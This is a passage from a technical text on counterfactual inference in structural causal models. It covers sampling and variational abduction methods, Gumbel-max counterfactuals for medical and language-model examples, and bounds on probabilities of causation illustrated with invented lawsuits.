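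Choosing one solution can therefore mislead. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) defines the ideal result of abduction for a non-invertible mechanism as the u with the highest prior density among those that reproduce the evidence. It treats the distance between this point and the true u as an irreducible error. In the bread example, this rule selects the hot oven, whose prior density of 0.352 exceeds the cold oven's 0.242, and would predict a loss of 3 points, although the cold oven is the more probable explanation.

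A mechanism may also have more exogenous inputs than outputs. Suppose that students differ in how much they gain from homework, so that Y = 0.7X + (0.4 + W)H + U_Y, where W is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. From Joe's three observed values we can now infer only that W + U_Y = 0.75. With twice the homework he would have scored 1.90 + W, which has a mean of 1.93 and a standard deviation of 0.20. His counterfactual score is still uncertain even though we have measured everything about him that can be measured. If the two inputs were simply added together, this uncertainty would not arise, because their sum would be the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

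The last difficulty is a missing variable in a nonlinear model, where the Gaussian formulas don't apply. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) covers the case in which one variable is missing and the other equations are invertible. Its formula amounts to trying each possible input for the missing variable. If Joe's homework is missing, a candidate value of U_H gives a value for H, and the equation for Y then gives the U_Y that his score requires. With additive noise, the candidate's weight is the prior density of U_H times the prior density of that U_Y. Dividing each weight by the total gives the posterior.

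A thousand candidate values are usually enough for one missing variable, and the calculation is almost as quick as subtraction. With ten missing variables, a thousand candidates for each would give 10^30 combinations.

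## Approximate abduction by sampling and learned inference

When a model is too dense for exact methods and its equations leave too many possible values of u to try them all, we have to approximate the posterior. The obvious tool is simulation, which can estimate any prior probability to within a small error using a modest number of draws, but that guarantee no longer holds once we condition on evidence.

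### Why conditioning is hard even to approximate

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard. Kwisthout explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that, unless fast algorithms exist for all problems in NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than always answering 0.5, which is off by at most 1/2. This holds even when only one variable is observed and each variable has at most three direct causes.

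Even approximating a counterfactual probability can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Suppose a lamp lights if 30 fair coins satisfy a certain formula, or if 60 other fair coins all land heads. The lamp is on. If the first of the 60 coins had landed tails, the lamp would still be on only if the 30 coins satisfy the formula. If no outcome of the 30 coins satisfies it, the probability that the lamp would still be on is 0. If even one of the billion possible outcomes does, that outcome has a prior probability of 2^−30, against 2^−60 for sixty heads, so the probability is about 0.999999999. An algorithm guaranteed to be within 0.49 of the true probability would therefore tell us whether the formula can be satisfied.

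Simulation handles this model easily before we know that the lamp is on. If only a few outcomes satisfy the formula, it estimates the probability of a lit lamp as 0, which is correct to many decimal places. But abduction divides one tiny probability by another, and we can't compute that ratio from two estimates of 0. We would need estimates with a small relative error, which Kwisthout notes are NP-hard to obtain for prior probabilities too.

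These are also worst cases, and researchers can still make simulation faster on particular networks. The method in *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) formally analyzes a simulation algorithm's running time to find the parts of a network that slow it down most, then rewrites those parts.

### What the positive result requires

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, later proved that a simulation algorithm can approximate conditional probabilities quickly in networks without extreme conditional probabilities. The local variance bound measures how extreme these probabilities are. To calculate it, we divide the highest probability of each value of each variable by its lowest as the variable's direct causes change, then take the largest ratio. According to Huggins, the bound must not grow faster than a polynomial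 in the size of the network, and Kwisthout adds that the number of observed variables must be limited.

Earlier guarantees were weaker. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) analysed running time using a "dependence value", the product of such ratios over all the variables. If thirty variables each have a ratio of 2, the dependence value is over a billion, while the largest ratio is still 2.

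The equations of an SCM violate the condition because their probability tables contain only zeros and ones. If changing a cause can change the value, the ratio is 1/0, which is infinite.

We can avoid this for ordinary queries by summing over the exogenous inputs. The rifleman with four response functions fires with probability 0.90 on a signal and 0.15 without one, so he holds fire with probabilities 0.10 and 0.85. The largest ratio is 8.5, so the condition holds. But a counterfactual involves two worlds that share the exogenous input, so the rifleman must act the same way in both if the signal is the same. The probability that his actions differ is therefore 0 when the signals match and positive when they don't, which makes the ratio infinite again.

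Failing the condition only removes the guarantee. Many SCMs are still easy to handle, and the methods below differ in which ones defeat them.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest method follows the definition of conditional probability:

1. Draw u from the prior P(u).
2. Solve the original equations and discard u if the result contradicts the evidence.
3. For each u that remains, replace the equation for X, solve again and record Y.

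The recorded values are exact draws from the counterfactual distribution. For the nervous rifleman, 73 per cent of draws end in the prisoner's death, so we discard only about a quarter.

The method accepts a share P(e) of its draws. If the evidence consists of 20 independent binary observations, each with probability 1/2, it accepts one draw in 1,048,576. Collecting 18,445 accepted draws, enough to keep the error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, then takes about 19 billion attempts. With 40 observations it takes about 20 quadrillion. More detailed evidence therefore makes the method slower, even when it leaves less uncertainty about u. The method fails for a continuous measurement, because a random draw almost never reproduces the exact value.

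### Importance sampling and probabilistic programs

Importance sampling draws u from another distribution, the proposal q(u), which should produce values that fit the evidence more often. Each draw gets the weight

w = p(u) / q(u) if u reproduces the evidence, and 0 otherwise

The weights correct for drawing from the wrong distribution. We then apply the action to each draw and take the weighted average of the outcomes.

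Suppose each of the 20 observed variables has its own exogenous input, a fair coin that either flips the variable's value or leaves it alone. We can draw everything else from the prior, then set each coin to match the observation. Every draw then reproduces the evidence and has the same weight, so we waste none.

Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019) built this idea into a probabilistic programming system, in which a user writes a model as an ordinary program with random draws and the software does the inference. In *MultiVerse*, they write that "abduction is the hardest part of the counterfactual procedure", because it requires the joint distribution of all the hidden variables. Their system runs the program once to record what the user observes and changes, then twice for each draw, once to explain the evidence and once with the intervention. N draws therefore take 2N + 1 runs, about twice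 as many as an ordinary conditional query.

One of their examples has the equation Y = X + Z + ε, where X and Z are standard normal and ε is normal with a standard deviation of 2. We observe Y = 1.2342 and ask what Y would have been had Z been −2.5236. The exact answer, from the linear formulas, is −1.50 on average. They compared their system with Pyro, an established probabilistic programming library, by the effective sample size. This is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative:

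(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Pyro had an average effective sample size of 15 when it drew 1,000 samples from the prior, with Y rounded to one decimal place so that some samples could match the observed value. With a proposal that sets ε to Y − X − Z, Pyro's average was 823, and MultiVerse's was 885.

Another comparison of MultiVerse and Pyro used 1,000 randomly generated models with 15 binary random variables each, few enough to calculate the exact answers by enumeration. With 5,000 draws, MultiVerse had a mean absolute error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0072 for Pyro. Pyro's error was higher because the standard way of using it draws a second time from the approximate posterior. MultiVerse was about 14 times as fast per draw, after adjusting for its use of 16 processor cores.

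These models suited the method because each exogenous input flipped its variable with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so no observation could change a weight by more than a factor of about 2.3. If the probability were 0.001, one observation could change a weight by a factor of 999, and a few draws would dominate the average.

Small losses in effective sample size also compound across observations. If one observation leaves an effective sample size of 885 out of 1,000, then weighting 100 observations together, each with the same proportional loss, would leave a fraction of 0.885^100, or about 5 in a million.

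A twin network turns the counterfactual into an ordinary conditional probability, such as P(Y* = 0 | Y = 1, X* = 0) in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021), but a sampler still has to find values of u for which Y = 1.

### Learning the proposal

A good proposal is easy to write down when each observation has its own invertible noise. For other models, Chen, Du and Tian (2024), in *Exogenous Matching*, train a neural network to produce one. They need only to be able to draw u, calculate its density and solve the equations. The training works as follows:

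1. Draw u from P(u).
2. Solve the equations in every world that the question involves, which gives outcomes y*.
3. Adjust the network q(u | y*) so that it gives a higher density to the u that produced y*.

Every draw can be used, because each u is a correct explanation of whatever it produces. Steps 1 to 3 minimise the average of −ln q(u | y*), and Chen and colleagues prove that this average, plus a constant, is an upper bound on the variance of the importance-sampling estimate. They also vary the worlds and the observed variables during training, so one network can be used for many questions. The main computation for abduction is then done in a single training run instead of separately for each question. Researchers call this amortised inference.

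In the paper's tests, the method outperformed other importance-sampling methods. The paper contrasts it with neural causal models, which learn an SCM's mechanisms from data but estimate counterfactuals by rejection sampling.

The proof assumes that p(u) / q(u | y*) stays between 1/κ and κ for some fixed κ. Chen and colleagues say that events with unlimited ranges of u are likely to violate this, and offer weaker versions of the theorem and a modified proposal for those cases. A more basic problem is that rare evidence seldom appears in training. If a particular combination of observations has a probability of one in a million, a million training draws contain it about once, so the network has to extrapolate from similar cases. The weights can reveal and correct a poor proposal only where q sometimes draws the right values of u.

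### Markov chains that can't move

Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a different approach. It starts from one u that fits the evidence and changes it step by step:

1. Propose a small random change from u to u′, with the reverse change equally likely.
2. Calculate the ratio p(u′)P(e | u′) / p(u)P(e | u).
3. Move to u′ with that probability, or always if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise, stay at u.

Over a long run, the chain spends time at each value in proportion to that value's posterior probability, provided it can reach every value. The total P(e), which is hard to compute, cancels out of the ratio. Chang (2025), in *Individual Causal Inference with Structural Causal Model*, recommends the method for a model with 50 exogenous variables and two observations, where infinitely many values of u fit the data.

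However, in an SCM that includes the exogenous variables, P(e | u) is either 0 or 1, and the chain can get stuck. In the dice game, suppose someone announces a sum of 8 and the chain starts from dice showing 3 and 5. Changing either die alone changes the sum, so the chain rejects every such proposal. All its samples would then have a difference of −2, although five rolls give a sum of 8 and their differences range from −4 to 4. A chain that raises one die and lowers the other would work, but designing such moves requires knowing which changes to u preserve the evidence.

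Allowing some error in the evidence helps only a little. Suppose the announcer names a wrong sum once in a thousand times, with the ten wrong sums equally likely. A roll with a different sum has probability 0.0001 of producing the announcement "8", so the chain accepts about one in 10,000 proposed steps to such a roll. The more reliable the announcer is, the longer the chain takes to leave its starting point.

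### Sequences

Many counterfactuals concern a sequence of events, and the evidence includes what actually happened after the point of the supposed change. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) applies this idea to models that generate video of a drive. Suppose a recording shows a car that kept its speed, and we want to know what would have happened had it braked. Direct prediction uses only the new action and the footage up to the moment it would have braked. The counterfactual also uses the later footage, because it shows what the other drivers were going to do.

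Particle methods handle a long sequence by dealing with its observations one at a time. They start with, say, 1,000 draws, called particles. At each step:

1. Draw the exogenous inputs for this step and add them to each particle.
2. Weight each particle by how well it matches this step's observation.
3. Draw 1,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to the weights, copying some and dropping others.

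If half the particles match each observation, 1,000 particles can be enough for 20 fair binary observations, whereas rejection sampling would need about a million attempts to get one sample that matches them all.

Copied particles share the early exogenous inputs of their common ancestor. If half the particles match at every step, then after 100 steps the 1,000 particles descend from only about ten of the original draws. They can still describe the present well, so the method suits tracking and forecasting. But a counterfactual that changes the first step needs the posterior over the inputs from the first step onwards, and about ten distinct values of the earliest inputs approximate it poorly. Using more particles, or adding moves that vary the early inputs, reduces the problem but takes more computation.

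### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. We choose a family of simple distributions q(u) and adjust q until it is as close as possible to the posterior P(u | e). The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(q(u) / P(u | e)) over draws from q. We can minimise it without knowing P(e) because P(e) only adds a constant.

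The simplest family, mean-field, treats all the exogenous variables as independent. Perov and colleagues consider it unsuitable for precise counterfactuals because these depend on the joint posterior. The approximation can be far off, as in the case of Joe, a student about whom we know only that he scored 1.5 on an exam. His score is 0.9 U_X + 0.4 U_H + U_Y, where the three inputs are independent and standard normal before we observe the score.

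If the score is measured exactly, nearly every independent q gives probability to inputs that the evidence excludes, so the divergence is infinite. We therefore assume that the score has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the score he would have had with H = 2, the mean-field approximation gives the correct mean, about 2.03, but a standard deviation of 0.13 instead of the correct 0.38.

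Earlier, ignoring the correlations in the true posterior made this answer too uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Mean-field optimisation makes it too certain, because it shrinks the range of every input to avoid combinations that are inconsistent with the score. The reported uncertainty approaches zero as the measurement error does. A family of distributions that allows correlations, such as normal distributions with a full covariance matrix, would give the correct answer here.

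### The Gumbel-max model

A variable with several unordered categories needs a mechanism that turns probabilities into one outcome. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a device from the study of consumer choice. Let p_j be the probability of category j given the variable's causes. Each category has its own exogenous input

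g_j = −ln(−ln(u_j)), with u_j uniform between 0 and 1

which follows the standard Gumbel distribution. The outcome is the category with the highest score, ln p_j + g_j. Category j then wins with probability exactly p_j, so the mechanism can reproduce any table of probabilities.

Suppose a patient who takes medicine recovers with probability 0.2, stays the same with probability 0.5 and gets worse with probability 0.3. With surgery, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A patient took the medicine and stayed the same. What would have happened with surgery?

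Abduction has to find Gumbel values that make "same" the winner. We could draw all three from the prior and reject the draws in which another category wins, which would keep half of them here. Oberst and Sontag also give a method that rejects nothing:

1. Draw the winning score M from the standard Gumbel distribution and assign it to the observed category.
2. For every other category, draw a score G_j = ln p_j + a standard Gumbel value, and push it below M by replacing it with −ln(e^(−M) + e^(−G_j)).
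3. Subtract ln p_j from each score, which gives the posterior draw of g_j.
4. Add the new log probabilities, ln p_j′, and see which category wins.

The method works because the size of the highest score is independent of which category has it. The table shows the calculation for one draw in which every uniform random number is 0.5.

| Outcome | Medicine, p | Score | g | Surgery, p′ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
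| Recovers | 0.2 | −1.43 | 0.18 | 0.6 | −0.33 |
| Stays the same | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.06 | 0.1 | −1.24 |
| Gets worse | 0.3 | −1.10 | 0.10 | 0.3 | −1.10 |

In this draw, the patient would have recovered. Over many draws, patients who stayed the same on medicine would have had the following results with surgery, shown alongside those of the other patients.

| Outcome with medicine | Would have recovered | Would have stayed the same | Would have got worse |
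|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stayed the same | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Got worse | 0.29 | 0 | 0.71 |

Weighting the rows by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and adding them gives the original probabilities for surgery, which are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Abduction redistributes these probabilities among the patients without changing the total.

We can check the diagonal without simulation. If category i occurred, the probability that it would have occurred anyway is

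1 / Σ_j max(p_j, p_j′ × p_i / p_i′)

For "stayed the same", this is 1 / (3 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2. The formula follows from treating e^(−score) as the waiting time for an event, with the outcome being the event that happens first. Surgery multiplies the rate of each event by p_j′ / p_j, which is 3 for recovery, 0.2 for staying the same and 1 for getting worse. A later event can happen before the original first event after surgery only if its factor is larger.

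Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability, and it explains the zeros in the table. A patient who got worse on medicine would not have stayed the same with surgery, because 0.2 is less than 1. With two categories, stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment with the better average outcome never harms anyone. The modeller chooses to assume stability, since other mechanisms with the same probabilities give different counterfactuals.

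### A test on simulated patients

Oberst and Sontag tested the model on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They generated records of 1,000 patients, each with up to 20 time steps, and hid glucose levels and diabetes status. They then estimated the probability of each change of state from the remaining data and computed a treatment policy that was best under those estimates.

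Abduction took little computation despite the length of the sequences. The model treats each patient's state as fully observed at every step, so it can infer each step's Gumbel values separately. If each observed change had a probability of 1/2, even rejection sampling would need only about two attempts per step, or 40 for a 20-step record. A sampler that had to match all 20 steps at once would need about a million.

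The estimated rewards suggested that the new policy was better than the one that had produced the records, but it did worse when run in the simulator. The average over counterfactual histories overestimated the new policy just as much. Abduction can't repair wrong transition probabilities, but it did help to find the error. About 10 per cent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of them and found that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model didn't include glucose, and had learned that stopping treatment usually leads to discharge when the other vital signs are normal.

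### Counterfactual text

A language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. Each choice is a categorical variable, so the Gumbel-max model applies. Ravfogel et al. and Chatzi et al. independently used it to ask what a model would have written if its prompt or weights had been different. At each position in the actual text, they infer a Gumbel value for every token in the vocabulary. They then change the prompt or weights and generate again with the same values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 500 tokens involves 25 million Gumbel values, but the rejection-free method can draw each of them directly.

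Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that Gumbel abduction raises the probability of the token the model actually chose, even if that token means something else in the new context. In their example, a program playing an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal.

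Suppose options 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 with the bear, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 with the lion. The formula for an unchanged outcome gives 1 / (1.2 + 0.6 + 1.2) = 1/3. Given that the program hid from the bear, the probability that it would have hidden from the lion is therefore about 0.33 instead of 0.2.

Pona and colleagues therefore perform abduction on an abstraction of the output, such as whether the action is cautious or courageous. Their method has three steps:

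1. Infer the noise behind the abstraction from its observed value, ignoring the exact tokens.
2. Use this noise to calculate the distribution of the abstraction in the new context.
3. Choose an action in the new context that fits the resulting abstraction, using Bayes' rule.

In the example, the program chose caution with the bear. Caution has a probability of 0.8 in both situations, so a Gumbel-max choice between caution and courage would again give caution, and the program would pick option 1 or 3. The method also needs only samples from the language model, not its internal probabilities.

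Pona and colleagues tested this method on a game about social decisions, short biographies and Reddit comments. It preserved the meaning of the original output more consistently than the token-level method did. For example, when they changed a model's treatment of gender, the token-level method failed to keep the profession in a biography.

The result depends on the choice of abstraction, which can come from an expert or another language model. Pona and colleagues warn that too few categories lose details of the case, while too many make the result hard to interpret. Their formulas put the inferred noise in the step that assigns an abstraction to an action. If each action had a single abstraction with certainty, this noise would have no effect, and step 1 would leave its distribution at the prior.

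### Saving the noise

Nobody needs to infer a language model's Gumbel values by abduction if the person running the model has saved them. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) uses this in a system where an operator tells a language model in plain words how to configure a mobile phone network. The model issues commands, the network responds, and the model writes a report. The operator then asks what report the model would have written if the instruction had been different.

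The program that runs the language model generated its random numbers, so Farzaneh and colleagues replay them with the new instruction. Nobody recorded the hidden conditions of the network, such as signal strength and demand, so these still need abduction. The only model of the network is a simulator that produces outputs but not their probabilities, so they cannot calculate P(e | u) for a Markov chain. Instead, they train a neural network on simulated examples to infer the conditions from the commands and measurements. This is amortised inference without importance weights, so nothing corrects the neural network's errors.

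The test of the method used 100 cases, with a detailed network emulator in place of a real network and a simplified version of that emulator as the simulator. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted network measurements.

| Method | Data speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the conditions, then run the simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Run the "real" network again with new random conditions | 0.28 | 0.52 |
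| Run the simulator with new random conditions | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Abduction with the simplified simulator predicted outcomes with smaller errors than a fresh run of the system being predicted. A fresh run has the correct mechanisms but different random conditions, and here the difference in conditions mattered more than the simulator's inaccuracies. Farzaneh and colleagues could measure these errors because the emulator let them repeat each case with the same random seed and a new instruction, which no operator of a real network can do.

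## What data leave undetermined

So far we have assumed that the equations and P(u) are known. In practice, people learn at least part of a model from data, and several models often fit the same data equally well. If those models disagree about a counterfactual, the answer depends on which one we choose, even if we perform abduction perfectly.

### Would Bob have fired?

Balke and Pearl illustrate the problem with Bob, a rifleman who follows the captain's signal 90 per cent of the time, whether the signal is to shoot or to release the prisoner. Today the captain signalled a release and Bob did not fire. Would he have fired if the signal had been to shoot?

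Bob has the same four response functions as the rifleman we met earlier: he may never fire (a jammed gun), obey, do the opposite (mixed-up signals) or always fire (nerves). If we call the probabilities of these j, o, m and n, Bob's past behaviour gives three equations:

- m + n = 0.1, because he fires on a release signal only if he is mixed up or nervous
- o + n = 0.9, because he fires on a signal to shoot only if he is obedient or nervous
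- j + o + m + n = 1

Three equations can't determine four unknowns. For any m between 0 and 0.1, the values n = 0.1 − m, o = 0.8 + m and j = 0.1 − m fit Bob's record exactly.

Abduction is easy for each m. Bob held his fire on a release signal, which leaves only j and o, with a total probability of 0.9. He would have fired on a signal to shoot only if he is obedient, so the answer is

o / (j + o) = (0.8 + m) / 0.9

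| Why Bob sometimes disobeys | j | o | m | n | Would have fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed gun or nerves, never confusion | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 8/9 |
| His responses to the two signals are independent | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Confusion only | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

If Bob only ever fails because he confuses the signals, his correct behaviour today proves that he wasn't confused, and he would certainly have fired. If his gun sometimes jams, the fact that he didn't fire is weak evidence of a jam, and the probability that he would have fired is 8/9. The record allows every value from 8/9 to 1 and no others.

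The middle row explains a mistake in an earlier version of the story, in which Balke and Pearl ask whether Bob would have come to a party if Ann had, given that both stayed away. They give a probability of 9/10 for the case in which Bob is sometimes ill. But his absence raises the probability that he is ill from 1/10 to 1/9, so the answer should be 8/9 there too.

More data would not determine m. A million more signals, or an experiment in which the captain chooses each signal by tossing a coin, would only make our estimates of the two 90 per cent figures more precise. To measure m, we would have to see how Bob responds to each signal at the same moment, which is impossible. Someone who knows from another source that Bob never confuses the signals can set m = 0 and get 8/9. The Gumbel-max model of Oberst and Sontag also gives 8/9, but only because its stability assumption amounts to m = 0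 when there are two outcomes.

The less reliable Bob is, the wider the interval becomes. If he obeys either signal with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, the answer lies between (2p − 1)/p and 1. The interval is about 0.99 to 1 for p = 0.99, 1/3 to 1 for p = 0.6, and 0 to 1 for p = 1/2.

### Two models that agree on every experiment

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical version of the last case. One fair coin decides whether a patient receives a treatment, and a second, hidden coin affects whether the patient recovers. In model 1 the treatment does nothing, while in model 2 it saves half of the patients and kills the other half.

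| Hidden coin | Model 1, treated | Model 1, untreated | Model 2, treated | Model 2, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies | dies | dies | recovers |
| 1 | recovers | recovers | recovers | dies |

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. These rates are the same whether we observe who takes the treatment or assign it ourselves, so no trial, however large, can distinguish the models.

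If a patient received the treatment and died, the hidden coin must have shown 0. Under model 1, this patient would also have died without the treatment, but under model 2 the patient would have lived. A court deciding whether the treatment killed the patient would get a probability of 0 from model 1 and 1 from model 2.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observations and experiments usually leave some counterfactuals undetermined. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers models without loops whose endogenous variables have finitely many values. For almost every such model, another model gives the same probabilities for all observations and experiments but a different probability for some counterfactual. Similarly, for almost every such model, another model gives the same probabilities for all observations but a different probability for some experiment.

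"Almost every" means that if we represent each model by a point in a finite-dimensional space, the exceptions have zero volume, just as a line has zero area in a square. If we draw a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception is 0.

Experiments do determine every counterfactual in some models. Suppose X is a fair coin and the equation for Y is Y = X. Any model that matches the experiments must make Y equal to X for every value u of the background variables, since otherwise some intervention on X would sometimes give Y ≠ X. This fixes every counterfactual. The same is true of a person who always obeys orders and of a working light switch. Such models have zero volume in the space of models, but they aren't rare among devices, because people build devices to respond reliably. They are much rarer in medicine and economics.

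The theorem also doesn't establish how much the rival models' answers differ, or for which counterfactuals. To prove it, Bareinboim and colleagues take two values of u that lead to different outcomes and swap the outcomes with some small probability. In one of their examples, this changes the probability of one counterfactual by only 0.005. A difference that small wouldn't matter to a court, but the difference for the treated patient would. So for each question, we need to work out how widely the possible answers range.

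### Bounds from a linear programme

A linear programme finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Solving a small one gives Bob's interval. The unknowns are the four probabilities, which must fit his record and can't be negative, and the quantity to maximise and minimise is o / 0.9. The extremes always occur at corners of the permitted region, so for small problems Balke and Pearl can list the corners and write the bounds as formulas.

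The method has been applied to an invented lawsuit. A company mails free samples of an antacid, PeptAid, to a random 10 per cent of the households in a city. Researchers then record who took PeptAid and who developed an ulcer within a month.

| | No sample sent | Sample sent |
|---|---|---|
| Did not take PeptAid, no ulcer | 32% | 2% |
| Did not take PeptAid, ulcer | 4% | 67% |
| Took PeptAid, no ulcer | 32% | 17% |
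| Took PeptAid, ulcer | 32% | 14% |

Mr Smith received a sample of PeptAid, took it and developed an ulcer. The company's lawyer correctly points out that PeptAid prevents ulcers on average, and the linear programme shows that taking it lowers the risk by between 15 and 23 percentage points. But the same data show that Mr Smith would have had at most a 7 per cent chance of an ulcer without it.

We can check this figure by hand. Because the company chose the households at random, both columns describe the same kind of people. If no sample arrives, 32 per cent of people don't take PeptAid and stay healthy. If a sample arrives, 67 per cent don't take it and get an ulcer. Nobody can be in both groups, because the first stays healthy without PeptAid and the second does not, so 1 per cent of people are in neither. Anyone who takes PeptAid when a sample arrives, but would have had an ulcer without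 it, must belong to this 1 per cent. People like Mr Smith, who received it, took it and got an ulcer, make up 14 per cent, so at most 1/14 of them would have had an ulcer anyway.

The argument requires no knowledge of how PeptAid works or why people take it, but it assumes that a sample can affect ulcers only by leading people to take PeptAid. In the story, the judge finds for Mr Smith.

### The probability of necessity

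Jin Tian and Pearl used the same technique for the probability of necessity, the probability that an effect would not have happened without its cause, given that both happened. Write x for taking a drug, x′ for not taking it and y for death. P(y_x′) is the share of people who would die if nobody took the drug. The lower bound is

[P(y) − P(y_x′)] / P(x, y)

or 0 if this is negative. The numerator is the number of deaths that would disappear if nobody took the drug, and the denominator is the number of people who took it and died. An upper bound has a similar form.

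P(y_x′) comes from a randomised trial, and the other two quantities come from records of what people choose to do. Without further assumptions, either source alone allows every value from 0 to 1.

In another invented lawsuit, Mr A took a drug by choice and died. A trial found 16 deaths per 1,000 people who received the drug and 14 per 1,000 who did not, so the manufacturer argues that the drug is nearly harmless. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it.

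The records seem to favour the manufacturer even more strongly, yet together with the trial they prove Mr A's case. In a population of 100,000 patients, 1,400 who avoid the drug die, as do 100 who take it. According to the trial, 1,400 of the 100,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The patients who avoid it account for all 1,400 of those deaths, so none of the 100 users who died would have died without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. The usual calculation from the trial alone, (16 − 14) / 16, gives 0.125. Apparently, terminally ill patients avoid the drug, and it kills some of the other patients who take it.

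But the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0 if the death rate without the drug were 15 per 1,000 instead of 14. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group measures that rate with a standard error of 3.7 per 1,000, which is far too imprecise to distinguish 14 from 15. Tian and Pearl count patients in thousands, so each of their groups has a million people and the standard error is about 0.12 per 1,000. Even then, the trial's sampling error alone makes the lower bound uncertain by about 0.12.

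Mr B has the same disease and has survived without the drug, and he wants to know the risk of starting it. The estimated risk is 0.2 per cent from the records and 1.6 per cent from the trial, but neither group of users resembles him. For someone who survived without the drug, the risk lies between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent. Tian and Pearl note that a new trial could measure it by giving the drug to a random sample of survivors who had not taken it, provided that people's hidden traits stay the same between the two periods. No such trial is possible for Mr A, because the people in his group have died.

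The bounds also show how much an earlier result depended on the model. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example of a drug that helps only patients with a natural resistance, about 2 per cent of those who died untreated would have lived with the drug. If everyone took it, 25 per cent of the population would survive. Patients who took it and survived make up 21.5 per cent of the population, so at most 3.5 per cent could be people who died untreated but would have survived with the drug. Since 48.3 per cent of the population died untreated, any answer from 0 to about 7 per cent is consistent with the trial and the records, and we need the equations to get the figure of 2 per cent.

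### When the unknowns multiply

A linear programme works if the counterfactual is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, but if two or more mechanisms are unknown, their probabilities often multiply.

Suppose a drug works only by lowering blood pressure. Pressure falls in 50 per cent of the patients who take it and in 10 per cent of those who don't. Of the patients whose pressure falls, 60 per cent recover, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The hidden inputs of the two mechanisms, one for pressure and one for recovery, are independent. A patient did not take the drug and did not recover. How likely is it that the drug would have cured him?

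Let s be the share of people whose pressure falls only without the drug, and t the share who recover only if their pressure does not fall. Either can be anything from 0 to 0.1. The drug turns failure into recovery in two ways. It can lower the pressure of someone who needs low pressure to recover, or prevent a fall in someone who needs high pressure. The probability is therefore

[(0.4 + s)(0.5 + t) + s × t] / 0.85

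where 0.85 is the probability of not recovering without the drug. The result ranges from 0.235, when s and t are both 0, to 0.365, when both are 0.1. If we ignored blood pressure and used only the recovery rates of 35 per cent with the drug and 15 per cent without it, the upper bound would be 0.412. Balke and Pearl show that leaving out an intermediate variable in this way never tightens the bounds and almost always loosens them. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) builds on the same principle, using whatever part of a causal diagram is known to narrow the bounds on probabilities of causation.

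This formula is easy to maximise because it rises with both s and t. Larger formulas can have several local peaks, and an optimiser that stops at a lower peak returns an interval that is too narrow. Balke and Pearl warn that such bounds are false, since the true answer may lie outside them.

One way to deal with this is to use a credal network, a Bayesian network in which a variable can have a set of possible probability tables instead of a single one. All the values of j, o, m and n that fit Bob's record form such a set. Algorithms for credal networks search for the smallest and largest probability of the counterfactual over every permitted combination of tables.

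Another way is to fit many complete models with expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess at the probabilities of the response functions, performs abduction on each record in the data, averages the posteriors to get a new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Suppose Bob's record contains equal numbers of both signals. If we start with a probability of 0.25 for each response function, the method settles on a model in which Bob would have fired with probability 0.891. If we start with 0.49 each for obedience and confusion and 0.01 each for the other two, that probability is 0.989. Both models reproduce Bob's record perfectly.

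The lowest and highest answers from many starting points approximate the bounds. They always lie inside the true interval, so too few runs make the counterfactual look more certain than it is. People can still use bounds on real questions, and *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) includes a case from palliative care.

### Assuming that nobody responds the wrong way

If the interval is too wide to be useful, we can narrow it by assuming more about the mechanisms. The most common assumption is monotonicity, which means that changing the cause in one direction never moves the outcome in the opposite direction. For Bob, it means he never has the signals mixed up, which makes the answer 8/9. For a dangerous drug, it means the drug never saves anyone, an assumption epidemiologists call "no prevention".

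Tian and Pearl prove that under monotonicity, the trial and the records together determine the probability of necessity exactly, and that it equals the lower bound given above. Mr B's risk is also fixed, at 0.2 per cent.

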